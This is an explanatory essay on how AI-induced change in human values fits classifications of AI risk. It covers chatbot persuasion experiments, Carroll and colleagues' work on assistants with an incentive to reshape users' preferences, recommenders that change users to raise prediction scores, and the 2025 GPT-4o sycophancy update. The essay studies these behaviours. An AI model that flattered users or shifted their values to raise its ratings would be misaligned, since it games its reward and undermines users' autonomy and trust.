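# Where AI-induced value change fits in classifications of AI risk

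## Human value drift and the three-way division of AI risk

AI-induced value change is a change in what people care about or think is right, caused by interacting with artificial intelligence (AI). People ask chatbots for advice about jobs, money, health and relationships, and over time the answers may change what they want from life as well as what they do next. Some writers on AI safety consider this a risk because an AI system might damage human values by accident, or someone might use one to change other people's values on purpose.

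Classifications of AI risk mostly sort harms by their causes. A well-known one divides them into accidents, misuse and structure, which roughly means the incentives surrounding a technology. It was designed with car crashes, faked videos and nuclear deterrence in mind. It is less clear whether a slow change in what millions of people value fits any of these categories, and the answer depends a good deal on what "value" and "change" mean.

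### Values, opinions and passing preferences

Psychologists use the word "value" for something broad and durable. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals, tied to feeling, that people use as standards for judging actions, people and events. Values apply across situations, so someone who values loyalty will care about it both at work and at home. People also rank their values by importance. Most care about both family and success, but they differ in which they put first when the two conflict. So when people's values change, they usually re-rank the values they already hold, and seldom drop one altogether or adopt a new one.

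An attitude is narrower than a value because it has a particular object, such as a politician, a tax or a building project. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, reports the psychologist Milton Rokeach's account of an attitude as a set of beliefs about one object or situation, some factual and some evaluative. An attitude can therefore reverse when only the factual beliefs change. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If an assistant convinces this person that the area is degraded scrubland, they may come to support the project while caring about forests as much as before. If the assistant instead presses them until they judge that economic needs matter more than the environment, their value judgement changes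 while their factual beliefs stay the same. A pollster who asked only whether they supported the project would record the same change in both cases.

Researchers often blur the distinction between values and attitudes. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) notes that survey researchers regard values as deep and abstract, but usually measure them with sets of attitude questions about religion, politics, work and so on.

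Experiments with chatbots can have the same problem. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and four with a neutral chatbot. Where the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot did not change significantly. The experiment measured lasting changes in judgments of particular acts, which do not establish the change in moral values that the title claims. Someone can come to judge one manager's favouritism less harshly, perhaps after hearing an excuse for it,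 and still value fairness as much as before.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closer to measuring values themselves. They gave 200 American adults dilemmas that set personal ambition against obligations to others, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes where they live now. In each of three rounds, participants read a different dilemma, wrote advice for the person in it and then filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. In the second round, three quarters of the participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The models had instructions to help people think but not to recommend anything. The other participants read a fixed AI-written text instead.

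Some people give high ratings to everything on a questionnaire, which reveals little about their priorities, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating before comparing scores. They then subtracted the score for values that concern others (tradition, security, care for people) from the score for values that serve the self (achievement, independence, pleasure). Relative to the readers, people who had talked with a chatbot moved towards values that serve the self by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. After one more task, without AI, the gap had almost disappeared. The median session lasted 29 minutes.

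Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's value hierarchy, which changes slowly over years, from the priorities that are active while the person makes a judgement. Their chats changed the active priorities, but there is no sign that they changed the hierarchy. Teng and colleagues found a lasting change in opinions and Rahman's team found a brief change in priorities, but neither found a lasting change in values. Even a short intervention can produce such a change, though. Steinert cites an experiment in which a self-persuasion exercise led people to give more importance, for up to a month, to the welfare of those close to them.

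### Change, drift and corruption

Value change is any lasting change in what a person or a population cares about or thinks right. The term does not imply that the change is good or bad. "Lasting" is a matter of degree, but half an hour is clearly too short and five years is clearly long enough.

Value drift is gradual value change that nobody chose as such, although people may choose each step that leads to it. A lawyer who decides each evening to stay an hour longer at the office may become someone who puts work first without ever having decided to. Steinert thinks that most value change is involuntary and happens as people grow older or as their lives change, for instance when migrants adapt to the values of their new country.

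Other writers use the phrase more loosely. The *value drift* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, applies it to any change in the values of an individual or a community, including welcome changes, such as people growing wiser. The *value drift* entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, uses the term for AI systems as well as people.

Machine-learning researchers use "value drift" for AI alone. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked language models questions, such as whether to stop immigration, at successive points in their training and tracked how far the answers leaned towards support, opposition or neutrality. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) applies the term to personas, simulated people whom a language model plays through a series of conversations. Drift in both papers is a change in what a model produces,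 which can occur without any drift in humans. Humans could also drift while a model stays the same, for example if it gave its users the same slightly biased advice every day for five years. In what follows, value drift always means drift in humans.

Value corruption is value change that is bad by some stated standard. Without a standard, "corruption" only means change that the speaker dislikes. One possible standard is what the person would endorse after careful reflection. In a related test, Sharma and colleagues call a value judgement inauthentic when it is untrue to the person's own values, meaning deep guiding principles rather than "shallow preferences". The person in their forest example who gives way to pressure without noticing it has made an inauthentic judgement. Someone who hears the economic case, thinks it over and is glad to have changed their mind presumably has not.

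Preventing value change can also do harm. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on LessWrong, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. An assistant that froze its users' values would cause no value change, but it might still wrong users who would otherwise have outgrown a prejudice.

### From two categories to three

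For some years, people who wrote about AI risk worked mainly with two categories. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called this the prevailing approach and set out to extend it.

Accident risk is the risk of harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. The remedy is for engineers to be more careful, patient or competent, and to build systems that cope with unfamiliar conditions and whose workings people can inspect.

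Misuse risk is the risk that people will cause harm by using AI unethically. The clearest cases involve malicious intent, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. The remedy is to restrain the wrongdoer. Governments can punish offenders to deter others, and researchers can review dangerous work before publishing it, so that fewer people have the means to cause harm.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, either a person misusing the system or the system going wrong. Some harms involve neither, which they illustrate with the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive powers into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways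 mattered. But if this reading is right, the railways contributed to the war by changing what each government thought it had to do, even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

The third kind, structural risk, arises from how AI and the incentives around it shape each other, and a change in one actor's conduct would barely reduce it. Suppose AI makes it easier to find an enemy's hidden missiles. A country that fears losing its missiles then has a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if its leaders are competent and want peace and no AI system takes part in the fighting. More careful engineering would not help much, and there is no wrongdoer to restrain. The remedy is to change the incentives of all the actors together, through regulation and liability law within countries and shared norms and institutions between them.

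In practice, a thought experiment separates the categories by asking whether the harm would mostly have gone away if one engineer, or one ill-intentioned user, had behaved better. If so, it was an accident or a case of misuse. Its causes are structural if it would have been about as likely anyway.

Real cases do not always fit a single category. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to stop, although early commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that jerky braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers' decision and commercial pressure both caused the crash. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an EA Forum post that draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, therefore treats structure as a perspective on any risk,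 including accidents and misuse. In the comments, one co-author reduces the scheme to malice, incompetence and incentives, says that all three are often mixed together, and doubts that anyone can say what it means for a harm to come "mostly" from one of them.

The division has nevertheless lasted, with some alterations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making artificial general intelligence safe, lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In effect, it splits the old accident category into misalignment, where the AI system knows that the developer did not intend what it is doing, and mistakes, where the system causes harm without realising it. Structural risks remain a large and varied group, but the plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

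### An invented example: the advice assistant

Suppose an AI assistant gives personal advice to 100 million people. When they start using it, 60% of them rank duty to their family above their career. Five years later, 50% of the same 100 million people do. Suppose also that the assistant's advice caused the fall, though in real life that would be very hard to show.

A fall of ten percentage points among 100 million people is a net change of ten million people. More may have changed their minds, since some could have moved the other way. The fall counts as value change because it has lasted and concerns how people rank two values across their lives. Whether it also counts as corruption depends on a standard that nobody has yet stated. Even calling it "drift" would be premature, because the word implies that nobody chose the outcome.

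The number of users in this example is plausible, since it is modest beside the 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week, on an estimate that Teng and colleagues cite. The speed is harder to judge. Steinert reports that young people in Turkey became more individualistic and competitive between 1989 and 1995, while the economy around them was changing, so a population's values can move in about five years. But a study of Central and Eastern Europe found that the collapse of communism, a much bigger upheaval than a new app, had not significantly affected people's values even five or six years afterwards. The direction of the change, away from family and towards the self, resembles what Rahman and colleagues saw in their dilemmas. However, that effect faded within the session, and they did not test whether thousands of small nudges add up, as the example assumes.

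The description leaves out three facts that matter for classifying the case. One is who, if anyone, intended the fall. The company may have wanted customers who work longer hours and pay for more services, a government may have pressured the company, or nobody may have thought of it.

Another question is who foresaw the change. Foresight is separate from intention, and it comes in degrees. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* borrows a legal scale with five levels: intent, a known side effect, a known chance of a side effect (recklessness), a chance that one ought to have known about (negligence), and a true accident. If the company noticed the trend in its own surveys in the second year and carried on because the product was selling well, the fall was unintended but hardly an accident.

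The remaining gap is whether rival assistants had the same effect. If people who used them kept their old ranking, the company could have prevented the fall by designing its own assistant differently. But if every assistant that people were willing to use would have had this effect, about ten million people would still have come to put their careers first even if the company had shut its product down on the first day.

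## When a change of values counts as a harm

The invented advice assistant led about ten million people to put their careers above their families. We have to decide whether that outcome is a harm before we can classify it as an accident, misuse or a structural risk, because a classification of risks excludes harmless or welcome changes. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on making AI systems act in line with human values, and found that negative effects on those values were among the main risks behind the research. But whether an effect is negative depends on the standard used to judge it, and people disagree about which standard to use.

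In *Understanding value change* (2022), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes four verdicts on a change in values: it is progress, it is regress, it is morally neutral, or people don't know enough to tell. The last is common with new technology, because nobody yet has the experience needed to judge its effects.

### The objection that values have always changed

People's values changed long before AI existed, and technology often helped change them. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, a study of moral revolutions, examines four historical episodes in which technology played a noteworthy part. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes six ways technology can change values: it can give people new options, make a choice easier or harder, make new relationships possible, change what people expect of each other, shift the balance of power between them, or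 change how they see a situation.

Reliable contraception changed values mainly by reducing the risk of pregnancy, which made sex outside marriage more acceptable. Some couples then had children without marrying, and on one account that Danaher and Sætra cite, this also weakened the stigma on unmarried parents, which nobody had anticipated. The mechanical ventilator changed values by giving doctors the option of keeping a body going after the brain had stopped. This preserved organs for transplant but raised the question of whether it was right. Most ethicists came to accept the practice, and doctors acquired a new concept, brain death. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that such concepts in turn shape a technology's moral effects.

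Values can change in these ways without anyone arguing for the change. The advice assistant could weaken duty to family without recommending that, by finding its users better jobs in other cities (a new option) or by writing the awkward message to their parents (an existing option made easier).

Some people regard the looser rules about sex and marriage as progress, and others as decline. Danaher and Sætra describe such changes in what people believe to be good and right without taking sides, and they leave open whether the moral truth ever changes. A sceptic could build on this neutrality to argue that if the same change is corruption on one ethical view and improvement on another, people who warn that AI will corrupt human values may only be saying that they expect their own side to lose.

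The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future* (2023). Hanson assumes that human culture is very flexible, that it has changed about as fast as technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years, and that technology and the economy will change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. At that rate, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years would now. People alive today could then live alongside descendants whose values seem alien to them, even if nobody built an advanced AI. On this view, much of the fear of AI with the wrong values is fear of changes that would happen without it. Hanson's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) attributes part of the fear to prejudice against metal minds and part to a fear of change that ignorance makes worse.

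Joe Carlsmith's essay *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* splits Hanson's case into two claims: that future AIs will be more like us than the usual story of AI risk suggests, and that future humans will be less like us. Only the second claim bears on value change in humans, and it is a forecast. Even if it is correct, it doesn't determine whether people should worry about human drift as well as AI or relax about both.

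Hanson also thinks that people in the past would have voted against most of the changes that were coming if they had understood them. If long-term change has been good on the whole, he says, that is partly because people didn't foresee it. People afterwards call the changes good, but they hold the values that those changes produced, so their approval is weak evidence that the next change will be an improvement. History is evidence against the idea that every change in values is a harm, though it doesn't show how to tell which changes are harmful.

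### Earlier values, later values and reflection

Calling a change of values good or bad requires baseline values to judge it by. People usually use the values held before the change. By that baseline, the advice assistant did harm, because ten million people who once thought family should come first now live by a ranking of values they would have rejected before.

However, by the earlier values of the 40 million users who already put their careers first, ten million people have changed for the better. A population has a single baseline only if everyone in it started out in agreement. Using each person's own earlier values is also a problem, because almost any re-ranking looks bad by the ranking it replaced, so people who outgrow a prejudice would count as harmed.

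A reader commenting on *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, a LessWrong post, proposes fixing this by judging an AI system's actions by the values that the person would have had without the system. People who would have outgrown their prejudice anyway would then not count as harmed. The verdict in the advice example stays the same, because without the assistant the figure would still be 60%. The commenter admits that this baseline would also rule out improvements that only AI could have brought about. It would also be hard to apply, because after twenty years of living with AI assistants, nobody could say with much confidence what people would have cared about without them.

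Judging the change by people's later values reverses the verdict. The ten million now believe that a career should come first, so by their own standard they have improved. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew raises the same puzzle about big personal decisions in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Someone deciding whether to have a child may expect parenthood to change what they value, and must choose between deciding by their present values and deciding by the ones they will have as a parent. This is a real dilemma for a prospective parent, but later values are far too lenient as a test for harm, because people mostly approve of whatever they have come to value. They may regret a change that did not fully take hold, so the test would judge more thorough manipulation to be less harmful.

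Asking what people would endorse on reflection avoids both extremes. Van de Poel gives the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants not to want one. The second desire seems a better guide to what the smoker values, even though he may act on the first. This standard would probably divide the ten million people who used the advice assistant. Suppose that, given time and good information, six million would feel they had been swept along, and four million would be glad they had stopped running errands for ungrateful relatives. The change then harmed the six million and benefited the other four million.

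Those numbers are made up, and nobody knows how to find the real ones. Van de Poel points out that desires about desires can themselves be unethical, and that deciding which conditions are ideal for reflection itself requires a value judgement. The woman might also reach different conclusions depending on whether she started from the values she had in the first year or the fifth, and she might well ask the assistant to help her think it through.

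Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, so that new information or experience can justify changing them. Of two users who now rank career first, one may have taken the demanding job and found that she loved the work, while the other read the same gentle hint a thousand times. Only the first has learned something, so whether the change is justified depends on how it happened.

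### How the change came about

In *1. Premise one* and the later posts of *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann (2023) develops this idea into a distinction between legitimate and illegitimate value change. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it can describe how a government came to power and how it rules, whatever one thinks of its policies. A value change is legitimate to the extent that the person determined the process themselves and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

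In each of her examples, someone comes to love jazz. Daniel dozes off at a concert he attends with a friend who loves jazz. He suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Most people would object to what happened to Elsa but not to what happened to Daniel, so the objection cannot be to loving jazz itself. Finley's case is less clear. A recommendation system shows Finley one jazz video after another, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to love jazz, but Finley did not set out to love it either, and the company designed the system more to make money than to teach Finley about music.

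Users of the advice assistant are in roughly Finley's position. They chose to ask for advice and could stop on any day. But each user saw only their own conversations, and only someone with survey data could see the fall of ten percentage points. It is difficult for people to correct a change they don't know is happening. If the company had published the trend in the second year and people had kept using the assistant, the same fall would have been more legitimate. The verdict would be the same if the assistant had raised the share of people who put family first from 60% to 70%. This makes the standard attractive to people who can agree about manipulation even though they disagree about families.

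Ammann's standard for legitimacy concerns how someone's values changed, so it can rule out changes that would make the world better and permit ones that would make it worse. Ammann accepts that it forbids pressing a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful, unless the people affected could somehow back out. One reader objected that some good changes require a period when turning back is impossible, and compared them to a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Someone might also read widely, think for a year and freely decide that cruelty is admirable. By Ammann's standard, nobody has wronged this person, even though they may go on to harm others.

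Judging a value change by how it came about also makes it harder to sort risks by cause, because both depend on some of the same facts, such as whether somebody intended the change. If only deliberate manipulation counted as a harm, every harmful value change would be misuse by definition, and unintended drift would be excluded before the sorting began. Ammann's criterion is wider, since people can lose control over their own values without anyone having taken it from them.

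According to Ammann, AI systems could cause illegitimate value change as a side effect of trying to predict what people want. For example, an assistant might get better at guessing a user's dinner order by narrowing the user's tastes to burgers and fries.

The opposite danger is that AI will block legitimate change. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which a simple, explicit measure of a value crowds out the richer original. When a school grades its students, everyone pays more attention to what grades capture and less to curiosity and wisdom, and people become less likely to realise that the grades leave something out. AI could strengthen this effect by pursuing the explicit measure more effectively. A person reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. A system that scores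 every applicant against the firm's existing criteria will pass over that candidate, and the firm won't learn that its criteria were wrong.

Ammann argues that blocking change in this way is a harm because people have a claim to shape their own lives, including what they care about. Adapting an argument from John Stuart Mill, she adds that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. Suppose 60% of users put family first, and without the assistant this would have fallen to 55% as some people realized they had been living by their parents' expectations. If the assistant kept reminding users of what they had said in the first year, the figure might stay at 60%. A survey would show no change, and judged by the users' earlier values, nothing would have gone wrong. The five million people whom the assistant kept from changing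 would show up only in a comparison with what would have happened without it.

One reader of the sequence argued that there is no good change of this kind to protect. In this reader's view, people should want their final values, the things they care about for their own sake, never to change, and what looks like healthy change is only a revision of the means. For example, a user might have put family first because she thought it would make her happy, and then found that it did not. The reader conceded that people do not clearly separate their final values from their other values, which makes the rule hard to apply. Many of the assistant's users could not say whether duty to family was an end for them or a means.

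### Can values be wrong by their own standard?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that human values could go wrong much as machine-learning systems do. These systems often fail on inputs unlike the ones they learned from. People can also make them fail with adversarial examples, such as an image altered slightly so that a classifier grossly mislabels it. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. AI could put people in situations that their moral development has not prepared them for, or find moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

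A commenter asked what "wrong" could mean here. When an image classifier calls a cat a dog, we can check the label against the animal, or at least against human judgement. Values seem to have no such external standard. If there is an objective morality, AI developers should presumably aim for that and ignore people's actual values. If there isn't, it is unclear how a value system could be misaligned with itself.

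Dai replied that a person's values probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations, and that outside it they give random outputs. It would be odd to treat those outputs as what the person really values, and odder still to have a powerful AI maximise them. The commenter objected that any final value is arbitrary in the sense that nothing further justifies it. The commenter also expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations, which is different from ranking them at random. Dai had no formal account but appealed to the intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. For example, a value learned in childhood about familiar situations seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain.

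The smoker who wants not to want cigarettes suggests a simpler reply to the commenter. People can find fault with some of their values by the standards of other values they hold, without needing an objective morality. A value system can therefore be misaligned with itself, though this does not establish which part should win. Another participant argued that gut reactions are the safety check, because a grand theory can lead someone to endorse mass killing while still feeling that it is wrong. Dai answered that gut reactions formed in a narrow range of circumstances too. If a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed conscious, few people would trust their gut on whether to switch it off. He eventually proposed that instinct and reasoning should check each other, while accepting that both can be wrong in the same direction.

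A different commenter argued that either people can never recognise the situations in which their values fail, and the problem is hopeless, or they can, and their complete values are immune. But people often recognise such failures only after the damage is done, as when a gambler understands on Monday why he lost his money on Saturday night.

Dai's answer works for strange situations, but the advice assistant mostly advised people about ordinary ones. People have been choosing between their families and their careers for generations, so the choice is well within the region where values make sense, and his answer gives no reason to call the ten million changes corrupt. It would apply better if the assistant began to imitate its users' dead grandparents, and people had to decide whether duty to family included doing what the imitation asked. Even then, it would be hard to say where the familiar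 region ended. Without an independent way to draw the boundary, anyone can dismiss a moral conclusion they dislike by saying it falls outside the region.

Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, take a more hopeful view of unfamiliar situations. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they treat values as tools that people carry over from earlier experience and try out on new cases, where they sometimes do not fit. When Google introduced its camera glasses in 2013, it presented privacy as the wearer's control over their own information. This was little help to other people in a restaurant or a changing room, who could not tell whether they were being filmed, and they worked out other ideas of what privacy required. Such rethinking may apply only to one device or change how people understand a value generally, and occasionally a new value emerges, as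 sustainability did. If so, people's values in unfamiliar situations are unfinished rather than random, and holding people to their earlier values would prevent them from developing new ones.

Adapting values to a new situation takes time. According to van de Poel and Kudina, Europeans had used the internet actively for about twenty years before the right to be forgotten took legal form in 2014. This right lets people demand the removal of some old information about themselves. If new situations arrived fifty times as fast, in line with Hanson's forecast, people would have about five months to adapt to each one before the next arrived.

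## Accident: value change that nobody intended

"Accident" seems the obvious name for a change in values that is for the worse and that nobody wanted. The test for an accident is whether a system did something its developers did not intend, which is easier to judge for a car crash than for advice. Developers may approve of every kind of answer their system gives without knowing how five years of those answers will affect the people who read them.

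### How a helpful system could corrupt values

In 2018 Wei Dai suggested that even "aligned" AI systems (roughly, systems that try to do what their users want) might unintentionally corrupt human values. Dai listed four ways this could happen.

The first is the novelty already described, which could also come from AI giving people too much power too quickly. People who could edit their own memories, for example, would have to decide which griefs to keep, with nothing in their upbringing to prepare them. AI could also create options that some part of human motivation cannot resist, such as much more addictive versions of today's games and social media. A commenter thought this was one of the easiest routes to catastrophe to imagine, with almost everyone spending their lives in an addictive virtual reality.

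Dai's third route starts with an honest attempt to find out what people like. A system might try many options and keep whichever gets the most positive response. That option could be something people deeply value, or it could exploit a weakness in how they judge things, and the response would look the same either way. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities already exploit such a weakness in the part of the mind that estimates how much good we are doing. The last route is a persuasive but wrong moral argument, which an AI might produce simply because a user asked for help thinking something through.

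Dai accepted that some of this would happen without AI, since people invent addictive things anyway. He expected AI to make it worse by speeding up such inventions more than it speeds up our understanding of how to handle them.

One commenter objected that an AI that shared its user's values would share their dislike of being corrupted, and would be clever enough to see the danger. Dai replied that many people are not worried about this, and their AI systems might be no more worried than they are. Even if the user were worried, the system would face choices it could not settle alone, and it might not know how to ask the user about them without influencing the answer. A very cautious system might then do almost nothing, while a less cautious one might corrupt the user despite trying hard not to.

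A researcher in the same discussion thought Dai's comparison of human values with machine-learning systems was weaker than it looked, because image classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they learned from, while human reasoning has coped with surroundings very different from those it evolved in. Dai agreed that careful reasoning might eventually reach the right answer, given time and friendly people to talk to, but thought it could often be wrong in the meantime.

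His argument is an analogy and does not establish how likely any of the four routes is, but it shows that the accident test may have trouble with them. A system that offers an enjoyable game, or gives its honest best argument on request, is doing what its developers built it to do, and any failure is in the user's judgement.

### When the system can change what counts as success

Dai's third route can be put into numbers. Suppose a user gives study a weight of 0.7 and entertainment a weight of 0.3, and her AI assistant can follow one of two plans. Plan A gives her 10 units of study and 2 of entertainment, which is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 to her. Plan B gives her 3 units of study and 13 of entertainment, which is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 13 = 6.0, so Plan A is better.

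But suppose plan B also changes her. After a few months on it, she cares less about study, and her weights become 0.4 and 0.6. Plan B is now worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 13 = 9.0 to her.

| Weights on study and entertainment | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.7 and 0.3) | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| After plan B (0.4 and 0.6) | 5.2 | 9.0 |

If the developer scores the assistant on how satisfied the user is afterwards, plan A earns 7.6 and plan B earns 9.0, so the assistant prefers plan B. The assistant does not have to deceive her, and if asked at the end, she will truthfully say she is very satisfied. A smaller change would also be enough, because plan B scores higher than plan A as soon as it brings her weight on study below 0.54.

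Most methods for training AI systems don't account for this possibility, because they assume a fixed reward function, the rule that turns outcomes into scores. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the rule depend on the person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and other aspects of their state of mind, which the system's actions can change. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The user's situation is normatively ambiguous because plan A is best by her original weights and plan B by her later ones.

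In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so he rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each one after that +100. If the system's score is the sum of Bob's ratings at the time he makes them, converting him gives the system a positive total from the third step onwards.

The same thing happens to the user with two plans if the assistant repeats its plan every term and her weights change after the first term. Plan A earns 7.6 each term, while plan B earns 6.0 in the first term and 9.0 in each later one. Plan A leads by 15.2 to 15.0 after two terms, but plan B leads by 24.0 to 22.8 after three. An assistant that plans three terms ahead therefore has a reason to change her that an assistant planning one term ahead lacks.

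Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences, where a change from the first to the second is irreversible. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. But making systems short-sighted does not solve the problem. Clickbait gets clicks today and loses users' trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it even when a far-sighted one might not.

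The developer could instead score the assistant by the user's original weights. This would pick plan A, but it can trap people in the values they started with. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developer fixed its goals when the patient still approved of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would keep encouraging those ways of thinking even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

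They compare eight scoring rules and find that every one either leads to influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. Under one of their own proposals, the system may act only if the result scores at least as well as having no system, by every set of preferences the person might have. Suppose that without the assistant the user would get 8 units of study and 4 of entertainment, which is worth 6.8 by her original weights and 5.6 by her later ones. Plan A scores lower than this by the later weights, and plan B does by the original ones, so the assistant must do nothing.

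Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences are changing without a theory of how to do it. But their result makes the accident test hard to apply. To call plan B a malfunction, we need to know what the assistant should have done, and each of the eight answers has a flaw. If the developer asked for satisfied users and got them, the system also did not disobey the developer.

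Sometimes, though, developers intend a system to succeed in a particular way. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. They regard the second method as a kind of cheating, because the designers specified the goal and forgot to rule out this way of reaching it. They call an incentive hidden if a system behaves as though the incentive were not there, and they wanted to know what could make a system start acting on one.

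In the first experiment, a program had the simple task of predicting two numbers. The best guess for both is zero, but a deliberately bad guess about one makes the other easier to predict in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. The researchers then added a second layer of training, which runs many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With enough copies, the programs often learned to give up accuracy now for an easier task later, although the measure of success had not changed.

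The researchers then simulated a news service in which showing users an article always made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. Recommenders with the second layer of training became accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. Once accuracy passed 60%, they caused more change than ordinary recommenders that were equally accurate. Because the researchers programmed the simulated users' interests to change, the experiment doesn't show how easily real people change. It does show that engineers could give a system an incentive to change its users simply by adopting a better training method.

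This fits the accident category fairly well. The designers wanted the system to achieve accuracy in one way, and it did so in another, so engineers have a fault to correct, even if they don't yet know how. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none of them would benefit from its own influence. This worked on the simple task but failed in the news simulation. They also warn against overcorrecting by giving a system an incentive to keep people's preferences the same. They generally favour just removing its incentive to change them, because people should remain free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

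### The GPT-4o update

A clear accident of roughly this kind began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had not intended this, and it began withdrawing the update three days later.

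OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users to help train its models. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's user forum, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This resembles the mistake of scoring the assistant on its user's satisfaction. A year earlier, Carroll and colleagues had suggested that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is close to scoring them by people's final preferences. People rate an answer after reading it, so an answer can earn a better rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding something.

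The update clearly meets the test for an accident. The model behaved in a way its developers did not want, they said so, and they could undo it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to the reports engineers write after an outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised remedies one would expect after an accident, including better training methods and more guardrails for honesty.

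It is much less clear that anyone's values changed. The full update was in use for only a few days, and OpenAI's statements include no measurement of what users cared about before and after it. If the model encouraged someone to quit their job in anger, they may have done so and regretted it without any change in their values. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a rare effect on values could have reached many of them, but we don't know whether there was any such effect.

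The sycophancy was also easy to see. If the update had been a tenth as flattering, users might have liked it, and it could have stayed in place for years, with much more time to change what people value.

### Experiments with writing assistants

Experiments with writing assistants, which suggest text as people type, provide better evidence about effects on users. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. In any given sentence, people with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote without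 help.

Participants' opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people whose assistant had favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect was small by the usual statistical standards (0.22 standard deviations), and it was about the same size when the assistant opposed social media. Even people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences leaned towards the assistant's side, so laziness does not fully explain what participants wrote. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

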